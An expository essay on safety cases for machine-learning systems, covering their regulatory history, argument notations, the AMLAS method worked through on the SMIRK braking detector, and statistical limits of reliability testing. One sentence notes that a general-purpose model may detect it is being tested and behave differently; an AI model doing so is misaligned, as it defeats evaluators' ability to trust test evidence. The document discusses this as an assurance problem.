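# Safety Cases for Machine-Learning Systems and the Evidence That Reviews Change Designs

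## What a safety case is and what training changes

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. British rules have required one for nuclear sites, offshore oil platforms, railways and military equipment. Since 2024, AI researchers and developers have been adapting the idea to large general-purpose models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) surveys and criticises this work. The adaptation is awkward because nobody writes a trained system's behaviour as rules that a reviewer could read. It also revives a long-standing doubt about whether writing and reviewing a safety case makes the system safer or only produces a document.

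### Claim, argument, evidence

Almost any object is dangerous if someone uses it badly enough. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) illustrates this by asking the reader to argue that an ordinary house brick is safe. The argument cannot be made until the brick's intended use is specified.

Suppose a household wants a brick to hold the hall door open. The claim is that the brick is acceptably safe as a doorstop in that hall. The evidence is a tape measurement showing that it sits 20 centimetres clear of the path people walk, plus a month in which nobody tripped. The argument linking them is that a doorstop can hurt someone by tripping them or landing on a foot, but people seldom trip over things outside their path, and nobody needs to lift a brick they can nudge with a shoe. This case would not show that the same brick is safe on a scaffold above a pavement, which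 is why every definition requires a stated use and setting.

The argument is the part of a safety case that tends to be missing. Kelly, who had reviewed a number of safety cases and discussed others with fellow reviewers, describes documents with hundreds of pages of fault analysis and little explanation of how the analysis relates to the safety objectives. On this view, a document called the Safety Case may not contain a safety case. The MOD, Britain's defence ministry, uses "safety case" for the argument with its evidence and "safety case report" for a summary of it. The nuclear sector uses the term more loosely. *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines a safety case as a structured argument but also uses the term for all the documentation.

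ONR's guide says the operator owns the safety case and is its main user, and the regulator also reads it, but practice has drifted from that. According to the Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*, offshore safety cases now run to 400 to 800 pages, and very few of the workers they protect will ever read one. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced new guidance meant to make the safety case a practical tool for managing risk again.

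### Hazard, risk and how much may remain

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a brick at ankle height. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Residual risk is the risk that remains after precautions are taken. Since no precaution brings risk to zero, a safety case is a claim about residual risk.

British law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers usually express the same duty as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* treats the two phrases as interchangeable for assessment purposes. The test deliberately favours safety, because an operator may decline a further precaution only when its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove. Under ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the operator of a plant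 that falls short of good practice has to show why meeting it would be grossly disproportionate.

If an employer owned the hall, leaving the brick bare would be hard to defend, because a felt sleeve would cost a pound and spare some stubbed toes. The employer would not have to rebuild the doorway for £3,000 to prevent an occasional bruise. ALARP thus requires more than an accurate description of the system. Someone has to list what else the makers could have done, and either do it or explain why not. In principle, this lets a safety review directly change the design.

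### Reading the diagrams

Long arguments are hard to follow in prose, and there are two notations for drawing them. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its symbols, which the doorstop example can illustrate.

| Element | Shape | In the doorstop case |
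|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The brick is acceptably safe as a doorstop in this hall |
| Strategy (how the claim breaks down) | Parallelogram | Argue over each hazard in turn |
| Solution (a pointer to evidence) | Circle | Tape measurements of the hall |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Adults only, ground floor |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Tripping and dropping are the only credible hazards |
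| Justification | Oval marked J | A month of watching the hall turned up no other hazard |
| Undeveloped claim | Rectangle with a hollow diamond beneath | Visitors with poor sight are safe |

The reader starts at the top rectangle and works down. A solid-headed arrow runs from a claim to its support, and a hollow-headed arrow runs to context, assumptions or justifications. By placing two rectangles under a third, the author asserts that the two lower claims, if both true, are enough to establish the upper one. A sceptical reader may want to go straight to the ovals marked A and the hollow diamonds, where the author has offered no support. According to the standard, a tidy diagram does not establish that its top claim is true.

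The other notation is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the London consultancy Adelard. It has only the three kinds of element in its name and leaves context and assumptions to accompanying text. In *Safety and Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Bishop (2010) defend their firm's choice by arguing that context is usually too rich for a flowchart. The MOD's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes claim trees, a close relative of CAE, as a simplified GSN. Both notations draw heavily on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 account of everyday reasoning, in which a "warrant" explains why the evidence bears on the claim. Bloomfield and Bishop admit that practitioners seldom state the warrant, even with the notations available.

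### Where safety cases came from

Published accounts date the start of safety cases to the 1950s or to 1965, depending on whether they mean the practice or its formal introduction. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction in Britain to 1965, the year of the Nuclear Installations Act. Under that Act, a plant needs a licence to operate, and a standard licence condition requires an adequate safety case. The country's first nuclear installations law and its nuclear inspectorate followed from the 1957 fire at the Windscale plutonium works, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Habli and colleagues place the idea of an explicit, structured argument in the 1990s, decades after the industry began writing safety cases.

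Other industries followed, usually after fatal accidents. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, gives a regulator's account of this history. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant killed 28 people in 1974, and the Seveso release in Italy two years later led to a European directive. From 1984, British chemical sites had to write safety reports. A fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 men in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry endorsed safety cases for the whole offshore industry, and Barrell (1992), head of the responsible government division, reported on the draft regulations in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. Kelly lists the Clapham rail disaster among the accidents that pushed regulators towards safety cases, and rail operators came under a similar regime. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) dates the turning point in defence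 to 1996, when a revised standard made safety cases an essential part of buying military systems. According to Bloomfield and Bishop, a companion standard of 1997 was the first anywhere to require a safety case specifically for software.

### Rules that prescribe and rules that set a goal

Safety cases spread as regulation shifted from prescriptive rules to goal-setting ones, and Wilkinson gives a British example of each. The 1965 regulations on power presses were prescriptive: they forbade anyone to use a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act of 1961 set a goal, requiring only that "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", and left the factory to work out which parts to fence and how. A safety case is the operator's argument that its own solution meets such a goal.

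Bloomfield and Bishop describe the problems that two official inquiries found with prescriptive regulation, which lists the steps an operator must take. An operator that has carried out those steps has met its legal duty, so an accident looks like the fault of whoever wrote the list. The list is based on past experience, which may be a poor or even dangerous guide to new technology. It also reflects the best practice of the year it was written, and can eventually stop an operator from doing better. These last two objections are serious for trained systems, because there is little past experience to base a list on.

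Prescription also has its defenders. Observers widely credited the power press rules with a dramatic fall in accidents, although Wilkinson doubts that anyone studied the causes closely and gives the factory inspectors much of the credit. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that detailed standards written for one industry are a credible alternative and that little serious research has tested whether safety cases are of net value. The two approaches are also less distinct in practice, because an accepted safety case is in effect a prescription that the operator has written for itself. Wilkinson explains that once the regulator accepts it, running the plant in any other way is an offence.

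### What training changes

A conventional program might have a one-sentence requirement to close a valve when pressure passes 10 bar. One line of code compares the reading with 10, and a test checks that the valve stays open at 9.9 and closes at 10.1. A reviewer can trace the requirement to that line and its test, and back again. If the limit drops to 8 bar, a programmer edits the line and the reviewer can see exactly what changed.

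In a camera system that must recognise pedestrians, no line of code describes a person. The program consists mostly of arithmetic on a very large set of numbers, its parameters, whose values are set by training. The model computes an output f(x; θ) from an image x and parameters θ. Training searches for a θ that makes the average penalty L(f(x; θ), y) small over a collection of examples, where y is the right answer for x. The makers choose the examples (the data), the penalty L (the training objective), the form of f (the architecture) and the method of search (the training process), but they do not choose θ directly. The formula has no separate term for a requirement such as spotting pedestrians on wet evenings, so the requirement takes effect only if the examples include wet evenings and the penalty for a miss is large.

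Repairs also differ, because retraining changes many parameters at once. If the developers add a thousand rainy photographs and retrain, the system may get better in the rain and worse at something nobody was checking. Even with the same data and procedure, training can produce a different model if it starts from different random numbers.

A reviewer who wants to examine decisions rather than results has to look at the data, the objective, the architecture, the training process and the safeguards around the finished model. AMLAS, a York method for arguing the safety of a single trained component, works through the component's development stage by stage. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases for general-purpose models to do the same. Their examples of decisions that belong in a safety case include changing training to make a model less able to help with chemical, biological, radiological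 or nuclear weapons, and weighing, before anyone builds it, an architecture that performs better but obscures the model's reasoning. They draw a comparison with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, where bird-strike tests are one step among many. They complain that too many AI safety cases rest on the developer having failed to find a problem in the finished model.

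The older literature contains an objection to this. Kelly notes that engineers generally rate arguments about process below arguments about the product, and Bloomfield and Bishop offer the slogan "What has been achieved not how hard you have tried". Choosing data and running a training procedure are more than evidence of effort, though, because different data produce a different product. The comparison with engines is the weaker part of the case. A developer who removes virology papers from the training data has to test the model to find out what it can no longer do, whereas an engineer who thickens a turbine blade can calculate the effect on stress. The decisions and the tests therefore depend on each other more for a trained system than for an engine.

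### When the design has changed

The design of a trained system is everything its makers choose that determines its behaviour: the data, training objective, architecture, training process, surrounding safeguards and permitted uses. A design baseline is the exact recorded version that a review or test refers to. It has to include the parameters because the design choices alone do not determine them. A design change is a difference between two baselines that alters what the system does or can do.

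Suppose a review finds that a vehicle's pedestrian detector performs poorly on wet evenings. If the makers retrain it on better data and it now behaves differently, they have changed the design. They have also changed the design if they leave the model alone but make the vehicle slow down whenever it rains. If they only run 500 more tests and rewrite a chapter of the safety case, readers may have good reason to be more confident, but the vehicle will behave as it did before. Changes to permitted uses are harder to classify. Software that refuses to drive after dark changes the design, while unenforced advice in the manual against night driving leaves it mostly unchanged.

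The reverse mismatch can occur when a developer ships new parameters under an old safety case, which still describes the previous system. Kelly advises that a safety case state which version of the system it covers. When developers retrain a model often, reviewers need that information to tell whether the case applies at all.

Changes to physical structures are easier to check. Wilkinson describes an offshore operator that expected safety case rules and moved its living quarters onto a separate structure at the end of a 70-metre bridge. It chose the length based on the predicted effects of a failure in one of the pipes rising from the seabed. Another operator, while preparing its safety case, found long runs of pressure-relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on modifications. These are hand-picked successes, and Wilkinson doesn't count the safety cases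 that changed nothing. Regulators who visited installations found that safety cases made some poor installations look better than they were and some well-run ones look worse.

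## Building the argument for one trained component

AMLAS, the York method for trained components, is short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) keeps those stages and adds lessons from use. The method's main scope is supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers, and does not include large language models.

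Each stage ends with a piece of the argument, and AMLAS provides a template for it called an argument pattern. A pattern is a GSN diagram with blanks. One claim, for example, reads roughly "{this component} satisfies its safety requirements in {this setting}". The team fills in the blanks and attaches its evidence. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) presented an earlier version of the patterns. Templates save effort, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

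| Stage | Inputs | Activities | Outputs | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Decide which requirements fall on the component | The component's safety requirements | The component meets its safety requirements in its stated setting |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Restate them in measurable terms; check them by expert review or simulation | Requirements on the model; results of the check | The new requirements keep the intent of the old ones, and the model meets them |
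| 3. Data | Requirements on the model | Specify, collect and check data | Data requirements; three data sets; a log of how the team made them | The data are good enough to build and test the model |
| 4. Learning | Requirements, development data, internal test data | Train candidate models, test them, choose one | The model; a development log; internal test results | The type of model and the way of training it suit the requirements |
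| 5. Verification | Requirements, the model, verification data | Test independently; prove properties mathematically where possible | Verification results and log | The model meets each requirement on data it has not met before |
| 6. Deployment | The model, the system around it, operating scenarios | Install the model, test the whole system, arrange monitoring | Integration results; logs of assumptions and expected errors | The requirements still hold in use |

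In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues took a pedestrian detector through all six stages of AMLAS, which they believe was the first comprehensive use of the method by people other than its inventors. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for cars on country roads. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a trained model examines the camera image. If the model detects a pedestrian and a filter does not flag the image as unusual, the car brakes.

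SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, where the weather is always fine, there is no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian is on the road. The team chose these easy conditions so it could finish a complete safety case, which still contained 34 separate items of evidence and argument.

### From a hazard to a number

Stage 1 starts with the car. At a hazard workshop, the SMIRK team identified two ways the system could hurt someone. It could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake hard for something else, which the team calls ghost braking. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but can do nothing about ghost braking. The team therefore requires the car to brake if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian.

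That requirement doesn't mention machine learning, and a conventional program would have to meet it too. If the car had a separate, conventional way of detecting pedestrians, the team could have set a less demanding requirement for the trained model. AMLAS assumes, in one of the ovals marked A, that whoever analysed the whole vehicle found the right requirements. A hazard missed in that analysis could therefore go unnoticed in all the later stages.

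In stage 2 the team turns the vehicle's requirement into something it can measure on a model. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, had already done this for a self-driving car approaching a crossing, and SMIRK adapts many of their requirements. Their car must stop if a pedestrian is crossing. From this they derive three requirements on the detector:

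- It must find pedestrians on or close to the crossing when the car is 50 metres away, which they give as the comfortable stopping distance from 60 km/h.
- It may miss a pedestrian in at most one video frame in five, because the next component in the car ignores changes that last a single frame.
- It must place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position, which they judge to be a sufficient safety margin.

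The detector must do all this throughout its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for. For this car, those are British roads in daylight and variable weather.

The 50 metres doesn't follow from the paper's own figures. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that the car loses about 20 km/h every second. From 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, it would stop in three seconds at an average of 8.3 metres per second, which takes 25 metres and leaves 25 to spare. The car would need the full 50 metres if it lost only 10 km/h every second, but then it would have no distance left for the time the software needs to decide. The expert review in stage 2 ought to catch this kind of discrepancy.

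SMIRK's detector must find 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres and miss no more than 7% within 50 metres. It may raise at most one false alarm per thousand images. In 99% of five-frame sequences, it must miss the pedestrian no more than once. A detector that missed 7% of frames at random would fail this last requirement, because it would miss two or more frames in about 4% of sequences (1 − 0.93⁵ − 5(0.07)(0.93⁴)), and the limit is 1%.

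The 93% comes from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that SMIRK could achieve it and later tested the whole system, but they did not derive it from a tolerable number of casualties. Paterson and colleagues sketch such a derivation for stop signs. They start with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. Dividing this by the number of signs the car will pass in that distance gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The frame rate and the car's decision rule then determine how many frames the detector has to get right.

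Borg and colleagues held a formal inspection of SMIRK's requirements specification with reviewers who work in automotive research and development. The inspection led to two new requirements, that the detector must recognise pedestrians of any size and that it must recognise them whatever their appearance, but neither was quantified.

### What the data must contain

Under AMLAS, developers write four kinds of data requirements. Relevant data resemble what the component will meet in use, and complete data cover the full range of those conditions. Balanced data contain enough examples of each important group, and accurate data have correct labels. Gauerhof and colleagues wrote 14 such requirements for their crossing detector.

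A vehicle-level hazard can lead to requirements on how training images are labelled. Before training, people draw a box around every pedestrian in the images. If a box leaves out an outstretched arm, a detector could match the box and still be more than 50 centimetres wrong about where the person is. Each box must therefore contain the whole pedestrian. Very large boxes would satisfy that rule but label empty road as part of a pedestrian, so a further requirement says that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.

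Gauerhof and colleagues then checked a public collection of driving videos, called JAAD, against their list. It fell short in several ways:

- The videos came from North America and Eastern Europe, so they contained no British pelican crossings.
- There was no fog, although the car was supposed to cope with it, and nobody was running.
- Most pedestrians were very close to the car, which is little help for a requirement that applies at 50 metres.
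- The collection lacked people with disabilities and people of different skin colours.
- Nobody carried an umbrella, a notable gap for a system meant for Britain.

The detector they trained on these videos did poorly. Its log-average miss rate, a standard average over a range of false-alarm settings, was 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall. For unobscured pedestrians between 50 and 75 pixels tall, who are generally farther away, it was 47%. Gauerhof and colleagues concluded that the public data were inadequate and proposed filming British crossings and creating artificial images. They did not report a detector rebuilt with such data.

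The SMIRK team generated its own images in the simulator. It sent eight human figures along 616 paths each, for a total of 4,928 scenarios. To judge whether the data was balanced, the team compared the mix of figures with statistics on pedestrian deaths in Sweden, then increased the share of women to reduce possible gender bias.

### Keeping the test data apart

Under AMLAS, a team makes three data sets. Developers train on the development data and can repeatedly check candidate models against the internal test data. They never see the verification data beforehand, and they release a model for testing on it only when they consider the model finished. Hawkins and colleagues explain that a developer who knows which image a model got wrong can find a model that handles that image but still has the underlying fault.

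People collecting verification data should seek out difficult situations that ordinary driving footage rarely shows. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a good verification set might include a car using its high beam in fog, on an icy road in the rain, with another vehicle approaching on the wrong side.

SMIRK used different teams and different images to develop and verify its model. Semcon led the development, and engineers from another company, Infotiv, led the verification. Each human figure appeared in only one data set. The model trained on two men and a woman, none dressed for road work. The verification set contained a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker.

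This makes the test demanding, but it also leaves a gap in the training data. The team required the data to include every type of pedestrian in the operating conditions. The three sets together meet this requirement, but the training set contains no children or road workers.

In stage 4 the team trained YOLOv5, an off-the-shelf object detector with about 7.5 million parameters. AMLAS requires a development log that records such choices and the reasons for them. On the internal test data, the model raised false alarms in 0.42% of images within 80 metres, four times the limit. Most came from simple shapes, particularly cones, used to represent harmless objects. The filter, a second trained model that rejects images unlike the training data, reduced the rate to 0.012%. The team had planned the filter from the start, so the failed test confirmed an earlier design decision.

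Stage 5 showed that the filter, which was meant to stop the car braking for cones, also made it miss more pedestrians. On the verification data the filter again brought false alarms under the limit, from 0.21% to 0.015%. Within 50 metres, however, missed pedestrians rose from 165 to 2,927, or from 0.18% of images to 3.2%. Of the 2,762 added misses, 2,546 were of the road worker, about 4% of his images. Presumably the filter rejected him because the training data contained nobody like him.

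Infotiv still concluded in its verification that SMIRK met every requirement, since 3.2% is below 7%. An average over all pedestrians can hide a problem with one group. The requirement to recognise people whatever their appearance might have exposed such a problem, but it had no pass threshold. Borg and colleagues discuss the results by group and identify those for children as the most problematic.

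SMIRK's sequence requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but the results use a limit of 3%. With the filter on, the measured figure was 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit in the specification. Without the filter, the figure was 0.13%.

### Testing the whole car

For stage 6, the team ran the complete system through 38 simulated scenarios. In the 25 with a pedestrian on a collision course, SMIRK always braked at the first opportunity and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with simple shapes.

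AMLAS also calls for a log of erroneous behaviour, so that designers can plan the system's response. SMIRK's filter was highly unreliable on close-up images, so the team now applies it only to objects at least 10 metres away. This change affects what the car does, which makes it the clearest example in the SMIRK paper of testing that shaped the design.

A real car's computer might need a compressed version of the model, in which case Paterson and colleagues would have the team repeat the verification tests on the new hardware. Assumptions also need monitoring. If the detector is safe only in daylight, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the car measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

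### When the team has to go back

Assurance work can change the model when a result sends the team back to an earlier stage, and Hawkins and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. Analysing the model's outputs in stage 2 may reveal new ways it could fail, which the team reports to the people analysing the vehicle's hazards. If no candidate model passes the internal tests in stage 4, the team must revisit its data or its requirements. For example, if most errors involve bright sunlight, it might collect more sunlit images. If verification fails, the team may have to return to training, data or requirements, and if the hardware is unsuitable, it may have to build a new model.

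For SMIRK, the natural step would be to add road workers to the development data and retrain the model. The team would then need to retest it with road workers the developers hadn't seen, because they would already know about the first road worker.

The method did not require the team to do this. The guidance makes a return mandatory when no candidate can meet a stated requirement, and SMIRK's average miss rate was within its limit. Whether the method changes a model therefore depends largely on the numbers chosen in stage 2. For example, a limit of 1% for each type of pedestrian would have required the team to return to its data.

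### Where the argument is weakest

Nobody can fully state what a pedestrian detector should do. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what they manage to specify the "semantic gap". They accept that it is very hard to write even a credible set of requirements for an open road, let alone a complete one. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, traces part of the difficulty to camera images, which are grids of pixel values that individually have nothing to do with pedestrians.

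SMIRK's false alarms are a small example of the gap between measurement and hazard, which appeared even in a simulator with one pedestrian. A detection counts as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the area they cover together. A badly fitting box around a child therefore counts as a false alarm, although braking would be the right response. Most of the false alarms that remained after filtering in the verification tests were of this kind.

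Under AMLAS, teams write down the assumptions, have experts review the requirements, and return newly discovered failures to the hazard analysis. This narrows the gap, but often only after something has gone wrong. Picardi and colleagues give the example of pedestrians pushing bicycles, who have caused failures in the past. A team that knows this can require enough examples of them in the training data.

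Gaps in the data raise a similar difficulty, because a completeness check covers only the conditions that someone has listed. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a detector for 43 types of road sign, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A systematic check can show that the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning, but it can't show that they lack signs with graffiti if nobody listed graffiti as a condition.

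The York researchers address this with adversarial verification data and monitoring in use, including statistical checks for inputs unlike the training data. SMIRK's filter is a monitor of this kind. Its treatment of the road worker shows that detecting an unfamiliar image isn't enough, because someone still has to decide how the car should respond. SMIRK doesn't brake for unfamiliar images, which is sensible when the object is a cone but dangerous when it is a person.

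The argument patterns include claims that the data and the development of the model are "sufficient", but they don't define how much would be enough. Gauerhof and colleagues call for a "sufficient" range of something in all five of their completeness requirements. Borg and colleagues deliberately removed the word and instead required all types of pedestrian and all distances from 10 to 100 metres. They could do that because their simulated world had only eight figures and one kind of weather.

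AMLAS requires the team to justify each such judgement in writing. A reviewer can then see the judgement and dispute it, which is better than leaving it unstated, but AMLAS provides no threshold. Statistics can help determine how many test images a claim needs, but not whether those images show the right things. Paterson and colleagues list precise safety metrics, and the safety justification for the data criteria, among their open questions. According to the Fraunhofer paper, the industry had no consensus in 2023 on which methods were sufficient for evaluating a trained component.

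Newer standards also leave some of this work to the developer. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the car industry's safety standards to AI. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), it provides guidance for a structured argument across the system's whole life. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the standard assumes someone has already turned the vehicle's acceptable risk into measurable targets for the AI component, which is the hard part of stage 2. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, addresses the whole vehicle. Hawkins and colleagues advise using AMLAS alongside system-level guidance like this, since AMLAS covers only the component.

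### What the published applications changed

The other published uses of AMLAS vary in how much they affected the model. The strongest candidate for a design change is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Paterson and colleagues report that clinicians, developers and safety engineers worked out together which treatments would be unsafe and turned these into requirements and constraints, some of which applied to the model's training. This suggests that the design itself changed, although the summary does not compare the system's behaviour before and after.

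In an application to prostate cancer diagnosis, a hazard emerged during clinical use that nobody had identified during design. The system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue on its map. This discovery changed the hazard analysis and sent the team back to stage 1, as intended, but Paterson and colleagues do not say whether the model changed.

Researchers produced a full safety argument for a satellite system that detects wildfires, covering missed fires and false alerts. Paterson and colleagues mention no resulting change to the model. In a statement on the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the company Craft Prospect says that applying AMLAS to a simulated wildfire mission helped it understand how to deploy and assure trained components. That is a benefit, but a customer's endorsement on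 the method's own website is weak evidence that the method makes satellites safer.

Outside researchers have also criticised and extended the method. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development, requiring a lot of manual work and connecting poorly with the safety case for the whole vehicle. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the stages to systems that learn by trial and error. Paterson and colleagues themselves claim only "some evidence of applicability" from the published studies, and are running further case studies to find out how effective the method is.

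## How much confidence tests and proofs can give

AMLAS sets no threshold for "sufficient" evidence. For a run of tests with no failures, a common kind of evidence, we can calculate statistically how many tests a claim needs. The number is practical for a modest claim, but the most demanding claims need far more tests than any programme could run.

### Three divided by n

Suppose a system fails on each use with some unknown probability p, and the result of one test has no bearing on the next. The chance that it gets through n tests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean run would be very unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against a large p. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean run falls to 5%:

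(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

SMIRK, the simulated braking system, went through 13 scenarios with harmless shapes and never braked for one. The exact formula, which is better for so few tests, gives an upper bound of 21% on the rate of false braking. Even if the 13 scenarios had been a random sample of its driving, a car that brakes for one harmless object in five could have produced the same result.

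A claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, a typical order of magnitude for nuclear protection software, needs 30,000 trials without a failure. A rig that runs one trial a minute would finish in three weeks. A claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the figure aviation uses for catastrophic failures, needs 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Running 10,000 copies side by side would cut the time to 34 years, provided none of them failed. A single failure in n trials or hours raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the team would need over 50% more testing to support the same claim.

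*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean run. It does not mean that this system has a 95% chance of being better than the bound, since that chance would depend on what one believed before the tests.

Two papers from 1993 showed that the obvious ways to avoid lengthy reliability testing don't work. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by Butler and Finelli, considered redundancy. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But experiments had shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and proving that a particular pair fails independently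 would take as much testing as measuring the pair's reliability directly.

Littlewood and Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that, if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, a system that has run for t hours without failure has a t/(t + s) chance of running another s hours without failure. Its chance of lasting another t hours is therefore only one half. They also considered good development practice, experience with similar products and mathematical proof, and concluded that none of these could justify confidence in a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour.

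### What earlier evidence can add

Below that level, earlier evidence can greatly reduce the testing needed. Bayesian inference combines a prior belief with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could defend one, and the result depends heavily on it when the tests produce no failures. In conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City, University of London helped develop, the assessor states only a target failure rate ε and a confidence θ that the system already meets it. Many priors fit those two numbers, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence once the test results are included.

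After n clean miles, the confidence that a car's failure rate is no worse than some limit p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues apply this to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In their example, a company aims for a hundredth of that rate and wants 95% confidence that its car is at least as safe as a human driver.

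- A company that is 90% sure of meeting its target before road testing starts with odds of 9 to 1. To reach 95%, or 19 to 1, it only has to about double them, which takes 69 million miles without a death.
- A company that is 10% sure starts at 1 to 9. It has to multiply its odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.
- The 3/n rule, which uses no prior belief, gives 275 million miles.

The first company's saving comes entirely from its initial 90%, so that number needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car. It could work without machine learning, and engineers could check it by conventional methods. Its θ would then come from the track record of systems verified the same way. The trained parts have no comparable track record to support a θ, and nobody yet knows how to prove their design correct.

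The method cannot support a claim better than ε, however many failure-free miles are driven. It also requires far more miles after a death than two standard Bayesian priors do. With one death on record, the confident company needs 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, compared with about 1 billion under the standard priors.

Less extreme claims require a practical number of test miles. If the limit is one failure per 1,000 miles and the target is ten times better, as might suit a farm vehicle on enclosed land, the confident company needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles. For very extreme claims, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) agrees with Littlewood and Strigini that the other evidence would have to support very strong beliefs before testing began.

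### Why trained systems strain the assumptions

These calculations assume that the tests are a representative sample of real use. A deliberately difficult verification set, such as AMLAS recommends, is good at exposing faults, but a system's failure rate on that set is not an estimate of its failure rate on ordinary roads. A general-purpose model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

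The tests also have to be independent, and neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. A ten-minute video at 50 frames a second contains 30,000 frames, which would support a claim of one failure in 10,000 if the frames were independent. If each stretch of 100 frames amounts to one trial, the video contains only 300 trials and the bound is 1%, a hundred times weaker. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to this problem by adding a second unknown, the chance that a failure follows a failure. Even with this extension, the tests need to be varied. SMIRK's verification images showed three human figures, and thousands more images of the same three would provide little evidence about a fourth.

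Confidence from testing also depends on the system staying the same. Developers of trained systems often retrain after a failed test and try again, which makes a clean run weaker evidence. Suppose a team builds 20 versions, all exactly at the unacceptable failure rate, and gives each a fresh set of tests. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the team reports only the version that passed, its claim of 95% confidence has very little support.

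Retraining after a successful test also weakens the evidence, because the clean record applies only to the parameters that were tested. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the old record still counts as evidence for the new version. In their example, version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the company wants to make the same claim for version B. If the company were certain that B is no worse than A, B would need no further miles. If it is 99% certain, B has to drive about 19 million miles without a death. If it is 80% certain, B has to drive 170 million, well over twice what A needed.

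The 20% chance that B is worse explains the last figure, which seems paradoxical because a good predecessor should help. In the most pessimistic case that fits the company's beliefs, A is superb and B is barely unacceptable. A's record is no evidence against this case, and a very long clean record makes it more plausible, so beyond some point the miles required of B start to rise again as A's record grows.

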